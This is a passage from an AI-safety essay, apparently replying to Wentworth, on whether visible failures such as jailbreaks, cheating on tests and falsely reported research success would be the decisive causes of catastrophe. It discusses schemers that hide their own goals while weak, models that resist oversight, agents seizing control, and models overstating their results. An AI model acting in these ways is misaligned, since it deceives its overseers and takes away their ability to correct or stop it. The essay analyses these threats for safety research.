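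Someone who accepts everything above could still object that a visible failure wouldn't be the real cause of a catastrophe. If a jailbroken model helped start a pandemic, the deeper cause might be years of neglected public health. If agents took control, the deeper cause would be that nobody knew how to give them the right aims. If false research led to disaster, the harm would come from the hidden problem the research left unsolved.

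Whether a fast-feedback failure was decisive is sometimes only a choice of label. Suppose that faulty wiring starts a fire in a building whose smoke alarm has no battery, and everyone inside dies. One person blames the wiring and another blames the alarm, but both agree that fixing either one would have saved the victims. Similarly, two researchers could agree that more honest models would have prevented a disaster, and that solving the hidden problem would have too. They would then agree on the facts and disagree only about what to call the cause. If "decisive" is defined to include failures that disable correction, the alarm's failure was decisive, but that definition doesn't help anyone decide whether to spend money on alarms or wiring.

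The dispute is substantive when the two sides expect different results from the same work. The route from cheating to loss of control is an example. If cheating on tests and resisting oversight both come from a general tendency to pursue a score, research that removes this tendency should reduce both. But if the dangerous models are schemers that have their own goals and behave well while they are weak, even eliminating all visible cheating would leave them unchanged. The proposed experiment that trains against only the easy hacks would partly test which explanation is right.

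Wentworth could also agree that a visible failure would be part of the cause and still see no reason to work on it, because he expects companies to fix it anyway. Whether they would is a factual question that doesn't depend on which label we choose.

One could divide the jailbreak problem into a safeguard that testers can break in minutes and an attacker whose success nobody sees until much later. The division matters only if it changes what people should do. If attackers mostly use unreported jailbreaks, patching the reported ones will achieve little, and better disease surveillance or vaccines might prevent more deaths.

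Whether corrupted research would be decisive depends on what would happen if the models were honest. Honest models might help people solve the hidden problems in time, in which case overstating success would have made the difference between safety and disaster. If the problems are too hard, honest models could only report that every attempt had failed, but this would at least give developers a reason to stop before building a system they couldn't control. A false report of success would take that reason away.
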